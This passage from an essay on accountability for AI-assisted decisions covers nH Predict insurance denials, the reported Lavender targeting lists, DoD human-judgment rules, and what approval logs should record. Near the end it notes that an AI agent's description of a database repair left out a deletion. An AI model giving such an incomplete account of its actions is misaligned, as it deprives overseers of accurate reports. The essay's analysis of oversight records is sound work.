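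The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is weaker evidence about the program than it appears, because the company changed who managed the care as well as the software, so either change could have caused the increase. UnitedHealth also gave evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide such care.

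According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), one measure of the plaintiffs' damages is the extra amount they paid for insurance because they expected the promised human review. On this theory, members could have lost money even if a doctor would have made the same decisions, because they paid for a review they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the rates it filed with regulators. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert evidence for a class action, so a decision on the main dispute was not imminent.

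The lawsuit is against the companies, not the coordinators or doctors. That seems right if managers set the targets, though it leaves open whether a doctor who signed a denial without proper review should also face a professional inquiry. Individual blame may be hard to assign, because UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees were involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. The patients' lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx process is also against the insurer.

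### Military targets from a machine's list

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Israeli forces had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's article, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The officers said this was often just long enough to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

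The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and military rules.

No court has established which account is correct. The accounts contradict each other about what the program did, but they could both be partly right about the reviews, since an army can require independent examination while some officers skip it. If the officers' figures were right and the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly identified. Checking that a target was male would have caught only the mistakes in which the program had marked a woman.

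The officers said that the person approving a target made the final decision with very little information. Some scholars hold that meaningful control over autonomous weapons requires a human decision shortly before each attack. A 20-second approval would formally satisfy that requirement. Others hold that humans can exercise control earlier, through a proper targeting procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come earlier, but doubt that procedures alone are enough if commanders do not understand the system.

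An officer who approved a name knowing he had no basis for it could not excuse himself by blaming the program. But he saw one name at a time, while those who allowed such brief checks knew the error rate and could foresee wrongful deaths across the whole list. International criminal law can also punish commanders who knew, or should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. Applying that rule here would require proof that particular attacks were crimes, and a short approval time does not prove that.

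US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not set a minimum time for that judgment or require a person to control every action. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only proposes targets for people to attack with ordinary weapons.

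In March 2026, *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US military's Maven Smart System had used Anthropic's Claude to suggest and rank targets for strikes on Iran. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can review targets in parallel and may have approved them days earlier. Only records of the individual reviews could establish that.

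### What a record of a selection must contain

A log that contains only a name, a selection and a time usually points to the selector. To trace responsibility further, an investigator needs to know how other people shaped the choice. The table shows what this would involve for the database repair.

| What to record | In the database repair | Whose conduct it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | The exact wording and order of A, B and C, and any way to decline | The developer |
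| Options withheld | Repairs the agent considered but left out, and the rule for leaving them out | The developer and the deployer |
| Information given | What the employee could see and what they opened, including any warning about deletion | The developer and the employee |
| Time given | The deadline and the employee's other work, beside the time they took | The employer and the employee |
| Cost of refusing | Extra approvals or work, performance targets, and what happened to people who refused | The employer |

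The record should also include the commands the agent ran, so that an investigator can compare them with the description of C. An incomplete record can be worse for the selector than none. If it includes the ten seconds an employee took but omits the 300 approvals due that day, the employee will look careless rather than the employer. Recording how long employees take could also make it easier to monitor them, so employers should not be free to use those times as another performance target.

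Withheld options are the hardest to record, because an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may not match how it produced the three repairs it showed. The software around the model can still save any drafts and scores, and the instruction to show only three repairs. It should save these automatically, because a summary by the agent could leave out the deletion, as the description of C did.

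Software logs rarely record the consequences a person would face for refusing a proposed action. Targets and warnings are in emails and personnel files, and in the nH Predict case the plaintiffs needed a court order to get them. An employer could attach the current targets and workload to each period's approvals, so a later investigator would not have to reconstruct them.

These records have to be kept long enough to be useful. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. But the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce some documents going back to January 2017, because the plaintiffs needed to compare its practices before and after it adopted nH Predict. For decisions about medical care or benefits, it would make sense to keep the record at least until the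 time limit for suing has passed.

Someone outside the organisation must also be able to read the record. The court in Minnesota allowed the plaintiffs to see documents on the aims and design of nH Predict but not its source code, which is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. Armies will not publish how they choose targets, but Loi and Spielkamp point out that auditors can also provide accountability if they have access to what the public can't see. An auditor with the approval logs for Lavender could find out how long officers took to decide and what was on the screen at the time.
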